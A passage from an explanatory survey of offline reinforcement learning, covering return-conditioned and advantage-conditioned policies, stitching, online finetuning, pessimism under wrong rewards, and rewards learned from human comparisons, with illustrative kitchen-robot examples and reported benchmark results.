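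An experiment with a point moving on a plane showed a similar failure. A penalised ring surrounded the goal, and the recorded episodes came from a random walk biased towards one corner. Walks that reached the goal usually lost more reward in the ring than they gained at the goal, and the return-conditioned models never learned to earn a positive return. The models did well when the reward instead rose smoothly towards the goal, though IQL, a value-based method, did better.

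### Removing luck from the labels

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that, with unlimited data, a model can reliably reach a target if and only if knowing that an episode met the target reveals nothing about how its chance events turned out. In the plate example, the stack survives one trip in five overall but every trip in the episodes labelled 10, so the model learns from episodes in which stacks never fall.

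Conditioning on the safe return can also fail this test. In their example, a safe action always pays 1, while a gamble pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. When both actions are equally common in the recordings, a third of the episodes with a return of 1 are gambles, so a model conditioned on a return of 1 averages −0.17.

Their method, ESPER, replaces an episode's return with the average return of episodes in which the agent behaved similarly. Every stacked trip gets the label 2, whether or not the plates survived, and every safe evening gets 6. It is difficult to group episodes by behaviour without also grouping them by luck. One network sorts the episodes into groups, and a second predicts the next situation from the history, the action and the group. Training favours groupings that help predict the agent's actions and penalises those that help the second network predict chance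 events.

On the gambling task, ESPER and the value-based method CQL both earned the maximum average of 1.0, while the Decision Transformer earned −0.02. In a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, ESPER won 81% of games, CQL 70% and the Decision Transformer 57%. The Decision Transformer did no better with 5 million frames of that game than with 250,000. In Connect Four, where a win scores 1 and a loss −1, ESPER averaged 0.99 and CQL 0.61. The paper reports the Decision Transformer's score as 0.8 in one place and at most 0.2 in another, so how far it trailed ESPER is unclear. ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment to form its groupings, and its training is sensitive to settings.

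Average returns can mislead when high returns depended on an opponent who may play better next time. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (Tang, Marques and colleagues, 2024) describes a game with two opening moves. A strong opponent can limit the return to 0 after the first and 1 after the second, so the second is safer. But the opponent in the recorded games moved at random, and both openings sometimes earned 6. A Decision Transformer conditioned on a return of 6 therefore treats both as good. ESPER's averages favor the first opening, because it earns more against random replies.

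Tang and colleagues relabel each action with its worst-case return, assuming that the opponent makes its strongest recorded reply and the agent then makes its best recorded move. They estimate this return by training a network with a loss that penalises overestimates 99 times as heavily as underestimates, which pulls the estimate towards the lowest outcome in the data. The method still averages over ordinary chance, so the recordings must show which events were the opponent's moves. It also cannot prepare the agent for a strong reply that no recorded opponent made.

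### Joining two episodes

Even in a task without luck, the best route may not appear in any single episode. Suppose the recordings contain 50 of each of these:

| Plates start on | What the person does | Return |
|---|---|---|
| The table | Carries them to the counter and leaves them there | 0 |
| The table | Puts them in the sink | 2 |
| The counter | Loads them into the dishwasher | 10 |

The best plan from the table is to carry the plates to the counter and then load them. It joins the first half of one episode to the second half of another, which researchers call *stitching*.

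A return-conditioned model's training data contains returns of 0 and 2 from the table. Given a target of 2, the model uses the sink, but no training example pairs the table with a target of 10. The user could set the target to 0 at the table and switch it to 10 at the counter, but only someone who already knew the plan would think to do this. Even then, a Decision Transformer may fail because it also takes the history into account, and no recorded episode that began at the table went on to earn 10.

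Q-learning finds the plan by working backwards. At the counter, loading is worth 10 and leaving is worth 0, so the best value is 10. Carrying the plates there earns nothing immediately but leads to a state worth 10, so it is also worth 10, compared with only 2 for the sink. Q-learning can join the two episodes because it passes values between them, but this also spreads wrong estimates.

A neural network might still generalise well enough to combine parts of different episodes correctly. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* tested this with a point that had to travel around a wall. Some training episodes covered the first part of the route and others the second. A small return-conditioned network did almost as well as the value-based methods, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. The small network also failed once episodes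 that went the wrong way from the start were added. Before that, it had apparently been taking the most common action at the start, which happened to be right.

The value-based methods also did far better on maze tasks that require stitching. But with only 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand manipulating a pen, the Decision Transformer beat both of the value-based methods tested, one of which was highly unstable. The value-based methods' performance recovered with 5,000 expert episodes. Tang and colleagues note that a hybrid called Q-Learning Decision Transformer replaces the recorded returns with Q-learning's estimates. The new labels can reflect improvements from other episodes, but they also contain any errors in the estimates.

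### Practising with relabelled episodes

A model can also improve on its recorded data by training on new episodes it generates itself. *Online Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022) starts with a pretrained model and a store of the best recorded episodes. The model runs a whole episode with a target of twice an expert's return, sampling its actions to add variety. The new episode replaces the oldest one in the store, and the model trains on the store before running another.

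A model asked for a return of 8 may earn only 3. The algorithm then changes the episode's label from 8 to 3, a step called *hindsight relabelling*. Without this step, the model would learn to respond to a request for 8 with behaviour that earns 3. When Zheng and colleagues left it out on a simulated hopping robot, performance soon stalled.

With relabelling, 200,000 steps of practice raised the score on one hopping dataset from 67 to 98. Across eight datasets for simulated walking, running and hopping robots, the gains totalled 50 points, compared with 6 for IQL. However, 31 of the 50 points came from that one hopping dataset. The two methods finished with nearly equal totals because IQL had started higher.

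Relabelling keeps the labels accurate but does little to steer the model towards better actions. Training on an episode labelled with a return of 3 makes its actions more likely when the target return is 3, but doesn't directly make them less likely when the target is 8. Progress depends on some episodes happening to go better and on the network extrapolating correctly from low targets to high ones.

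Suppose the robot has tried grips of 1 and 2 newtons, which earned returns of 0.1 and 0.2. A straight line through those points gives 80 newtons for a target return of 8, enough to break the plate. The relabelled episode then shows that 80 newtons leads to a return of −5, but does not directly show that 3 newtons would have been better than 2. As Luo and Zhu (2026) summarise the problem in *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients*, the model learns how the action changes with the target, but to improve, it must know how the return changes with the action.

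That diagnosis comes from *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024), which found the problem after pretraining on low-return data. To fix it, the paper adds a second training signal from TD3, an algorithm whose value network estimates how a small change in an action would affect the return. In the grip example, that estimate would favour a force slightly above 2 newtons.

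### Policy gradients after random data

Luo and Zhu removed the cloning loss from online training altogether and used policy gradients. These methods raise the probability of actions that led to better results than expected and lower the probability of those that did worse. The two they adapted, PPO and GRPO, limit each update using the ratio

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s,\hat R)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s,\hat R)}$$

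which compares an action's probability after and before the update. Hindsight relabelling corrupts this ratio. If the robot chose a firm grip with probability 50% under a target of 8, but would have chosen it with probability 1% under a target of 3, relabelling the episode makes a common choice look fifty times rarer than it was. Luo and Zhu found that relabelling made training with GRPO unstable, so they kept the original target.

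This version of GRPO repeatedly resets the simulator to the same state and runs a group of short continuations from it. Training makes an action sequence more likely if its continuation earned more reward than the group's average. PPO instead trains a value network to provide the baseline for comparison.

The table gives final scores after pretraining on data from an untrained policy, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert.

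| Simulated robot | Before practice | Online Decision Transformer | With TD3 added | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2.1 | 30.4 | 83.3 | 107.0 | 99.2 |
| Walker2d | 4.5 | 10.9 | 83.0 | 108.7 | 100.3 |
| Ant | 31.4 | 19.1 | 80.6 | 107.5 | 120.7 |
| Average | 12.7 | 20.1 | 82.3 | 107.7 | 106.7 |

Luo and Zhu conclude that the Online Decision Transformer made no meaningful progress from this start. It improved on Hopper but got worse on Ant, and it remained far below the other methods. With better pretraining data, it averaged 85.1 over six datasets for the same robots, compared with 116.7 for PPO and 129.6 for GRPO.

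The policy-gradient methods used several to tens of times as much interaction with the simulator, though far fewer training updates, so the comparison does not show which method learns most from a fixed amount of interaction. PPO was also unreliable. On a maze where the pretrained model succeeded half the time, training with PPO reduced success to zero, while GRPO reached 96%. GRPO relies on resets that are easy in a simulator but impractical in a physical setting such as a kitchen, though a variant that used a value network instead also performed well. All these experiments used correct rewards, and optimizing more strongly for a flawed reward would also reinforce its errors more strongly.

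### Conditioning on advantage

Another option is to keep the cloning loss but replace the return label with the action's *advantage*, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that situation:

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after the action and $V(s)$ is the average return from the situation. In the luck problem, the average is 4, so the safe trips have an advantage of +2 and the gamble has an advantage of −2. A model trained with "positive" and "negative" advantage labels chooses the safe trips when given the positive label.

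In practice, developers often estimate the advantage from a single episode. They add the rewards from the next few steps to the value of the situation reached, then subtract the value of the starting situation. The estimate therefore includes some luck again. A winning gamble has an estimated advantage of 10 − 4 = +6, so ten of the 60 episodes with positive advantage are gambles. The model then gambles one time in six and earns 5.3 on average, much more than the 2 from always gambling but less than the 6 from never gambling.

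Advantage can also help with stitching. In the plate recordings, the average return is 5 from the counter and 1 from the table. Carrying the plates to the counter therefore has an estimated advantage of +4, even though the episodes where people did this earned nothing. Carrying them to the sink has an advantage of +1, so a threshold between the two selects the better route.

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to robots at the company Physical Intelligence. Its model, $\pi^*_{0.6}$, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. People mark each attempt as a success or failure. The reward is −1 for each step, with a large penalty for failing, so a value network learns to predict how much longer the task will take. During training, the model receives the text "Advantage: positive" with an example if the action's estimated advantage exceeds a threshold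 set for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. When the trained model controls the robot, it receives the positive label.

The model is pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations labelled by the value network. It then trains on demonstrations of the particular task, with every action marked as positive. Next, it trains on the robot's own attempts, with the good and bad parts marked by the value network. An operator may take over during some of these attempts, and the algorithm marks all of the operator's corrections as positive. Amin and colleagues justify this by assuming that experts always correct well, but acknowledge that the quality of interventions varies. A clumsy correction is therefore also marked as positive.

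Training on attempts and corrections more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with training the same model only on demonstrations. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections raised successes per hour by 50%. In another test, the robot often folded a shirt with its collar facing down. Two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, brought its success rate to 97%.

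These gains do not come from the extra data alone. On T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues also tried PPO and a form of cloning that weights actions by their advantage, both on the same robot data. Both completed far fewer tasks per hour than $\pi^*_{0.6}$ and struggled to improve on the model trained only on demonstrations. Weighted cloning succeeded fairly often but worked slowly.

### Unreliable labels that barely change the action

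*ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weak points in this approach. The first is that each label comes from subtracting one value estimate from another, which combines the errors in both, and a threshold can then turn a small error into the opposite label. If a movement improves the value from −0.50 to −0.47 and the threshold is 0.02, the correct label is positive. But if the first value is overestimated by 0.01 and the second underestimated by 0.01, the estimated improvement is only 0.01 and the label becomes negative.

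The second weakness is that the label may have little effect. In $\pi^*_{0.6}$, the label enters as text and passes through the language-and-vision part of the model before it influences the part that produces movements. If "positive" and "negative" lead to nearly the same movement, asking for "positive" achieves little.

ALIGN predicts the label directly. Its classifier takes two frames from a recording and predicts whether the later one shows at least 30 frames' worth of normal progress. It trains on ordinary demonstrations, using the number of frames between two images as the correct answer. The classifier then labels the policy's training data by comparing frames 50 apart, so a pause or failed attempt should get a negative label. ALIGN also feeds the label into every layer of the part of the policy that produces movements.

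Wang and colleagues tested the method on two real robots, one stacking bowls and the other hanging a key. For each task, they combined 100 standard demonstrations with 100 that included deliberate mistakes and retries. The table gives the percentage of successes in 30 attempts.

| Training method | Bowls | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, standard demonstrations only | 46.7 | 6.7 |
| Cloning, all demonstrations | 50.0 | 3.3 |
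| Labels in the style of $\pi^*_{0.6}$, given as text | 50.0 | 26.7 |
| ALIGN's labels, given as text | 70.0 | 40.0 |
| ALIGN's labels, given to every movement layer | 90.0 | 56.7 |

The best earlier labelling method that Wang and colleagues tried scored 56.7% and 33.3%. On the key task, ALIGN succeeded 17 times and the earlier method 10 times, and chance could account for much of the difference. Wang and colleagues also caution that the results do not show whether the new labels and the new way of using them each help separately. The comparison does not test the full $\pi^*_{0.6}$ method, because none of the policies learned from their own attempts.

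The new labels were only somewhat more accurate. On separate bowl-stacking recordings, the earlier style of labelling identified 71% of the useful frames and ALIGN's classifier identified 79%, with almost equal precision. For the key, the rates were 86% and 89%. The classifier learns to recognise progress from elapsed time in ordinary demonstrations, so it measures progress through the usual routine rather than the quality of an action. If every demonstrator puts the glasses on the wrong rack, the classifier will count that step as progress.

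## Offline reinforcement learning with wrong rewards

Value-based methods such as Q-learning are sensitive to errors in the recorded rewards, because one wrong reward can distort the estimated value of every situation that leads to it. Even so, some offline methods learn to act well from rewards that are all zero, random or reversed. Part of the explanation is their pessimism about actions that the data do not cover.

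### How pessimism works

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a simple formula. The learner estimates the value of each action, $\hat Q$, and subtracts a penalty $\Gamma$ that is large where data are sparse:

$$\tilde Q(s,a)=\hat Q(s,a)-\Gamma(s,a)$$

Suppose demonstrators use a firm grip 400 times, with an average reward of 0.70, and a loose grip four times, with an average of 0.90. If the learner subtracts a penalty of $1/\sqrt{n}$ from the average reward of a grip used $n$ times, the firm grip scores 0.65 and the loose grip 0.40. The learner chooses the firm grip, because luck could easily explain a high average over four attempts.

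Online learners often do the opposite and add a bonus for uncertainty, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out. An optimistic robot would try the loose grip and find out how good it is, whereas pessimism keeps an offline learner near the behaviour in its data. The offline learner can then compete with any policy the data cover well, even if they cover other policies badly, but it misses the loose grip if that grip is better.

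Some methods get a similar effect without an explicit penalty, either by keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour or, as IQL does, by learning values only from recorded actions.

The penalty depends on how much data there is and does not account for whether the data is correct. If a dataset wrongly records a reward of +5 for each of 400 broken glasses, the estimate looks reliable and the penalty is tiny. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when a learner's model cannot represent the true values, the resulting systematic bias does not show up as uncertainty where coverage is good, so pessimism cannot correct it. By the same reasoning, wrong rewards should ruin an offline learner.

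### Good results from useless rewards

Offline reinforcement learning often works well even when the rewards are wrong. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) replaced every reward in a range of standard datasets with zero or another constant. On many of them, the results were as good as with the true rewards, or better. An earlier version, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), suggests that this happens because many offline algorithms resemble behavioral cloning. One of the four it tested weights each recorded action by its advantage. If all rewards are zero, no action has an advantage over another, and the algorithm becomes plain cloning.

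That account does not explain how a learner with useless rewards could do better than a clone. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) reports many such cases. The study trained agents with three kinds of wrong reward: zero everywhere, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. One test used recordings of a partly trained hopping robot, which earns reward for staying upright and moving forward. On a scale where an expert scores 100, cloning scored 53. A pessimistic algorithm called ATAC scored 85 with the true reward, 94 with zero reward and 92 with the reversed reward.

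The reversed reward penalises every step the robot stays upright, so a robot that simply maximised it would fall over at once. The trained robot instead stayed up for an average of 998 steps out of a possible 1,000, compared with 457 for the robot in the recordings.

### Why the learner avoids the end of the recording

Li and colleagues explain the effect with a small grid world, where the true reward is +1 for reaching a key and −1 for touching lava. A recording stops as soon as the agent touches lava. Other recordings run to a time limit, and an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. A simple pessimistic algorithm assigns the lowest possible value to whatever might come after a short recording ends. It therefore rates long recordings above short ones, whatever their rewards, and the longest ones end at the key. All three wrong rewards produced the same policy, which reached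 the key, while a policy cloned from the same data failed.

The household robot's true reward is +1 for loading a plate and −5 for breaking a glass, so the reversed rewards are −1 and +5. Suppose it can load one plate per step indefinitely, and later rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. Loading is then worth −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. Recordings stop when a glass breaks, and the learner assigns a value of −20 to the unknown situation that follows. Breaking a glass is therefore worth 5 + 0.9 × (−20) = −13, which is worse than loading. If the learner instead valued the unknown situation at 0, breaking a glass would be worth +5 and the robot would do it immediately.

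Li and colleagues call this tendency a *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem that nobody gave it:

$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(\pi\text{ ever leaves the data support})=0$$

Here $V_{\tilde r}(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return under the recorded reward $\tilde r$, whether or not that reward is correct. The proof uses all reward functions that match the recorded rewards on the data, whatever their values elsewhere. A pessimistic algorithm has to do nearly as well as any well-covered policy under every one of these functions, including one that gives a very large negative reward for each step outside the data. A policy that often left the data would have a very low return under that function.

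The constraint covers the whole future, not only the next action. A cloned policy picks actions that occur in the data, but some of them lead to a point where the recording stops. The pessimistic learner plans ahead to avoid that point, which is its only objective if the reward is zero everywhere.

### Data that favour good behaviour

Staying in the data helps only if the policies that do so are good. Li and colleagues define *positive data bias* to measure this. Take a set of possible wrong rewards and consider every policy $\pi$ that solves the constrained problem for any of them to within a small error $\delta$. The data are $1/\epsilon$-positively biased if, under the true reward $r$, every such policy satisfies

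$$V_r(\pi^*)-V_r(\pi)\le\epsilon+O(\delta)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. A small $\epsilon$ means that any policy that stays in the data is nearly as good as the best one, or that the wrong reward still ranks those policies correctly. When $\epsilon$ is zero, the bias is infinite.

If an optimal policy produced all the data, the positive bias is infinite, because following that policy is the only way to stay within the data. Bad demonstrators can also produce a strong positive bias. If recordings stop whenever something goes wrong, long episodes tend to be good ones, which Li and colleagues call *length bias*. An expert who occasionally takes terrible actions may produce data with no positive bias, because a learner can repeat those actions without leaving the data, though cloning could still do well on such data.

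The main theorem is that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm learns a near-optimal policy from any reward in the set if the data cover the best policy's actions and have a positive bias. Offline reinforcement learning is therefore *doubly robust*, meaning that it needs either a correct reward or positively biased data, but not both. The theory ignores the difficulty of finding a policy that stays in the data, which matters in practice.

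If the data contain only safe situations and some safe policy can stay within them, the learned policy will probably stay safe, whatever the rewards. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 simulated tasks by deleting every recorded step that incurred a safety cost and then running ATAC. It stayed within the cost limit on nine tasks. The best specialised method for each task did so on seven, although it was given the full data and the limit. On the four tasks that involved moving in circles, ATAC's cost was about three to six times the limit.

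### Where wrong rewards did harm

The full study trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms: ATAC and PSPI, which are provably pessimistic; IQL and CQL, which are popular in practice; and the Decision Transformer. Fifteen of the datasets came from D4RL, a standard collection of offline recordings, and covered the hopping robot, a two-legged walker and a running robot called HalfCheetah. The table gives ATAC's scores, with cloning for comparison.

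| Data | Recorded behaviour | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d, replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
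| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

HalfCheetah episodes never end early, so every recording lasts 1,000 steps, whether the running is good or bad. On the medium data, wrong rewards led to roughly the same performance as cloning. The medium-expert data mix good and mediocre running. Without a correct reward to choose between them, ATAC scored about half as much as with the true reward, and well below cloning. Wrong rewards did little harm on the expert data because nearly all the recorded behaviour was good.

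The replay data range from early failures to competent movement, so a policy can stay within them in many ways. Training with wrong rewards still beat cloning by a wide margin on these data, but it lowered ATAC's scores by 19 to 53 points. The problem is clearer with PSPI. Trained on Hopper's replay data with the reversed reward, it kept the robot upright for all 1,000 steps in every test but scored only 31, against 101 with the true reward, apparently because the robot had learned to stand nearly still.

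CQL with wrong rewards failed on three of the four walker datasets below. To apply the theory, Li and colleagues deleted the moments when the robot fell, since a learner could otherwise "stay in the data" by falling. They also trained CQL on the shortened data with the true reward, which separates the effect of the deletion from that of the wrong rewards.

| Walker2d data | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Reversed |
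|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| Replay | 74.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Medium-expert | 109.3 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 28.0 |
| Expert | 108.3 | 108.3 | 108.2 | 108.0 | 108.1 |

Once the falls are removed, CQL fails on the first three datasets even with the correct reward. Li and colleagues suspect that its value estimates become unstable without marked episode endings. These runs therefore show that CQL is fragile but reveal little about its sensitivity to wrong rewards. HalfCheetah is a cleaner test because no falls had to be removed from its data. On recordings of random behaviour, CQL scored 31 with the true reward and between −5 and 1 with the wrong ones.

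Deleting the falls can also make wrong rewards look better than they are. On Hopper's random data, ATAC scored 6 with the true reward and between 18 and 31 with the wrong ones. But with the falls deleted, ATAC also scored 19 with the true reward, so most of the apparent advantage came from the deletion.

The other 15 datasets came from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening doors and inserting pegs. Each held ten scripted episodes and 100 noisy versions. For peg insertion, cloning succeeded 58% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and 92% with the reversed one. For picking objects from a bin, cloning reached 72%, but ATAC reached only 41% with the true reward and 37% with the reversed one. The researchers partly created the favourable bias in these data by ending each successful episode with a marker that made it count as lasting forever,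 while failures stopped at 500 steps. In the original tasks, all episodes have the same length.

The tuning also favoured the algorithms. For each dataset and kind of reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four pessimism settings for each algorithm that had one, and kept the setting with the best true score. A developer whose rewards are wrong would not have that score. The experiments therefore show that a suitable degree of pessimism often exists, but not that a developer could find it.

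Rewards in practice are more likely to be partly wrong than wrong everywhere. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) tested a method that learns to control blood glucose from patient-provided labels, reversing an increasing share of them. Performance deteriorated significantly only when all the labels were wrong. The paper suggests that pessimism explains this robustness, since the demonstrator who produced the recordings was probably already trying to keep glucose in a safe range. The experiment does not isolate the effect of pessimism, but its result agrees with the theory.

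### Why broader data need better rewards

Suppose the kitchen recordings also include evenings when someone stood idle. Standing idle earns nothing, so reversing the reward leaves it at 0, compared with −10 for loading plates and −13 for breaking a glass. The robot now stands still all evening. The rewards and the algorithm are the same as before, but the new recordings include another behaviour the robot can follow while staying within the data, and that behaviour scores highest under the wrong reward.

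Researchers usually advise collecting data that are as varied as possible. Variety can raise the best performance the learner can reach when the reward is correct, but when the reward is wrong, each new kind of behaviour gives the learner another chance to choose badly. Li and colleagues conclude that narrow data, deliberately chosen to favour the desired behaviour, may be better when good rewards are hard to obtain. They also warn that if the data are biased against what the user wants, even a correct reward may not produce the right behaviour, and relabelling the rewards cannot easily remove a social prejudice in the data.

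Shin and colleagues likewise found that rewards mattered most when the data were highly varied or came from several tasks. In one of their tests, the data came from a simulated robot travelling between random points in a maze. A person compared clips of these journeys and preferred those that fitted a counter-clockwise circuit. No recording showed a complete circuit, and nothing in the data alone favoured one. With a reward learned from a small number of comparisons, an offline learner joined fragments of different journeys and circled the maze.

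This makes reward-learning methods harder to test. If an agent performs well with a reward of zero, its performance with a learned reward is weak evidence of that reward's quality. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as well, and they estimate a dataset's bias from the worst resulting score. If 100 is the best possible score, the estimate is 100/(100 − worst score). ATAC's results give about 12 for Hopper's medium data and 1.7 for HalfCheetah's medium-expert data. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same three wrong rewards to screen its datasets, treating a dataset as unsuitable if agents still perform well with them.

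### The contrast with online learning

Li and colleagues argue that online learners lack this protection. An online learner explores, so it can discover behaviour that no dataset contains and receive whatever reward the faulty function assigns to that behaviour. The reward must therefore rank all possible behaviour sensibly, not only the behaviour in a dataset. For example, an online hopping robot with the reversed reward could discover that it can end the penalties by falling immediately.

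The paper infers this contrast but does not test it. All of its roughly 16,000 agents trained offline, and the claim about online learning is based on theory and earlier studies of faulty rewards. The inference is plausible for a learner that explores freely. But the protection comes from staying near known behaviour, which an online method can also do to some extent, for example with a KL penalty. An offline learner also loses the protection if its dataset already contains bad behaviour that a rater scored highly, such as hiding plates in a cupboard.

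### When offline reinforcement learning beats cloning

If wrong rewards often do no harm, are rewards worth collecting at all? *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares the two approaches, the second of which doesn't use rewards, when the rewards are correct. The paper's bounds depend on $C^*$, which measures how well the data cover the best policy. It is the largest ratio, across all pairs of situation and action, of how often the best policy visits the pair to how often the pair appears in the data. A value of 1 means the best policy produced the data.

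For tasks whose total reward lies between 0 and 1, the expected shortfall from the best policy is at most roughly

$$\text{cloning: }\frac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\frac{|S|H}{N}\qquad\quad\text{pessimistic RL: }\sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}}+\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}$$

where $H$ is the length of the task, $|S|$ the number of situations and $N$ the number of recorded steps. More data shrink both terms for reinforcement learning but only the second term for cloning. In a 100-step task with $C^*=1.01$, cloning's first term is 0.5, half of the largest possible reward, however much data the developer collects. Small flaws in the demonstrations therefore matter more in long tasks.

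With perfect demonstrations, $C^*$ is 1 and the first term disappears. Kumar and colleagues prove that no offline method can then do better than cloning in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. Reinforcement learning can still do better than cloning on near-perfect data if only a few moments are critical. For example, many routes to the dishwasher are equally good, but the grip on a wine glass must be right. The learner can use rewards to tell which deviations matter, whereas cloning treats them all as errors. In tests that included robot arms, mazes and video games, they found that offline reinforcement learning could significantly outperform cloning when rewards were sparse or data were noisy. On long tasks, it could learn more from sufficiently noisy data than cloning learned from expert data.

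Cloning far outperformed CQL on robomimic's human demonstrations, which seems to conflict with these results, but robomimic's rewards did not distinguish clumsy demonstrations from skilful ones. Kumar and colleagues also suspect that differences in tuning explain some of the conflicting findings. Offline reinforcement learning has more settings to adjust than cloning and does worse when developers can test only a few policies on the real task.

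Recent results are also mixed. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) compares cloning with IQL on data pooled from different kinds of robot. IQL averaged 52.1 and cloning 49.2. With 70% suboptimal data, IQL scored 6 points higher than cloning when the robots had to move forward, but 3 points lower when they had to move backward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends cloning as the first baseline in any offline study. If a more elaborate method cannot beat cloning, the data may hold too little information for improvement, or the method may be overfitting its value estimates.

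The pessimism that protects a learner from a wrong reward can also keep it from making full use of a correct one. Many offline methods add a cloning term to their training loss to keep the policy near the data. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that such a method cannot converge to the best policy if the recorded actions are suboptimal, because the cloning term keeps pulling the policy back towards them. The theorem does not quantify the shortfall in performance.

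### Rewards learned from crowd workers

In practice, wrong rewards usually come from a reward model that has learned imperfectly from people. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) recruited about 100 crowd workers with no experience of robotics or reinforcement learning to compare short clips of behaviour. They gave the workers five annotated examples per task and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold on a small set that experts had also judged. On one driving task, this process raised agreement with the experts to 98%. They then trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it to label the recordings with rewards for offline learning.

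Yuan and colleagues also trained reward models on comparisons that a program made using the true reward, to separate human error from other problems. The table gives average scores on nine datasets for the same three walking, running and hopping robots.

| Algorithm | Hand-written reward | Learned from error-free comparisons | Learned from crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
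| CQL | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 |

Crowd workers' comparisons were almost as useful as error-free ones. Most of the drop in performance came from turning comparisons into a reward for every step, which lowered CQL's scores far more than IQL's. On Hopper's replay data, CQL's score dropped from 95.1 to 1.8 with the crowd workers' labels and to 2.1 with error-free ones. The workers' labels were carefully filtered, so the results do not show how well either algorithm would perform with unfiltered labels.

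Human labels sometimes gave better guidance than the hand-written reward. Across three simulated driving tasks, IQL succeeded 71% of the time with rewards trained on crowd workers' labels, 70% with the hand-written reward, which combined eight factors, and 63% with rewards trained on the program's comparisons. On the left turn, it succeeded 70% of the time with the crowd workers' labels and 53% with the hand-written reward. The policy trained with the crowd workers' labels also drove more cautiously and followed the rules more closely. Each figure averages only three training runs.

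The feedback may have contributed little to some of these scores. On Hopper's medium data, IQL scored 50.8 with the crowd-trained reward, and Li and colleagues got 53.1 from IQL with no reward. On the replay data, the corresponding scores were 87.1 and 16.5. The two studies used different code and settings, so small gaps between their scores are meaningless, but the gap on the replay data is so large that the feedback probably made a large difference there.

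### Joining episodes that do not belong together

A learned reward can also mislead the learner even when it stays within the data. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. The recordings contain two routes from one starting point, with true returns of 4 and 2. The lower-return route passes through a junction that also appears in an episode from a different starting point. From the junction, that episode takes a step worth 2, which the reward model scores as 3.

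A value-based method joins the first half of the weaker route to this overrated step. The reward model also scores that first half at 1.5 when it is worth 1, so the combined route appears to be worth 4.5. Its true return is 3, and the learner has given up a route with a true return of 4. Every step in the combined route occurs in the data, so penalizing steps that are missing from the data does not prevent the mistake. A Decision Transformer avoids it here because it uses only the returns of whole recorded episodes.

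DTR, a method by Tu and colleagues, combines the two approaches. Its policy is a Decision Transformer that first imitates recorded episodes with high predicted returns. As training continues, the loss gives more weight to a value network, which can rate new combinations highly. DTR also trains several reward models, puts their scores on a common scale and averages them, so that one model's overestimate has less influence.

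On the same nine datasets, with the crowd workers' comparisons, the average scores were:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Decision Transformer alone | 67.5 |
| IQL | 73.3 |
| Earlier mixture of Decision Transformer and value network | 78.3 |
| DTR with a constant weight on the value network | 79.6 |
| DTR | 82.9 |

The Decision Transformer alone did worse than IQL, so avoiding most new combinations apparently hurt performance more than the false ones did. DTR did better than either, but its scores do not directly show that it made fewer false combinations, because the paper demonstrates that failure only in the constructed example. The benefit also depends on the reward being imperfect, since rescaling the rewards helped when they came from a learned model but lowered the average score by about 13% in a test with the true rewards.

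## Fixed sets of preferences with wrong labels

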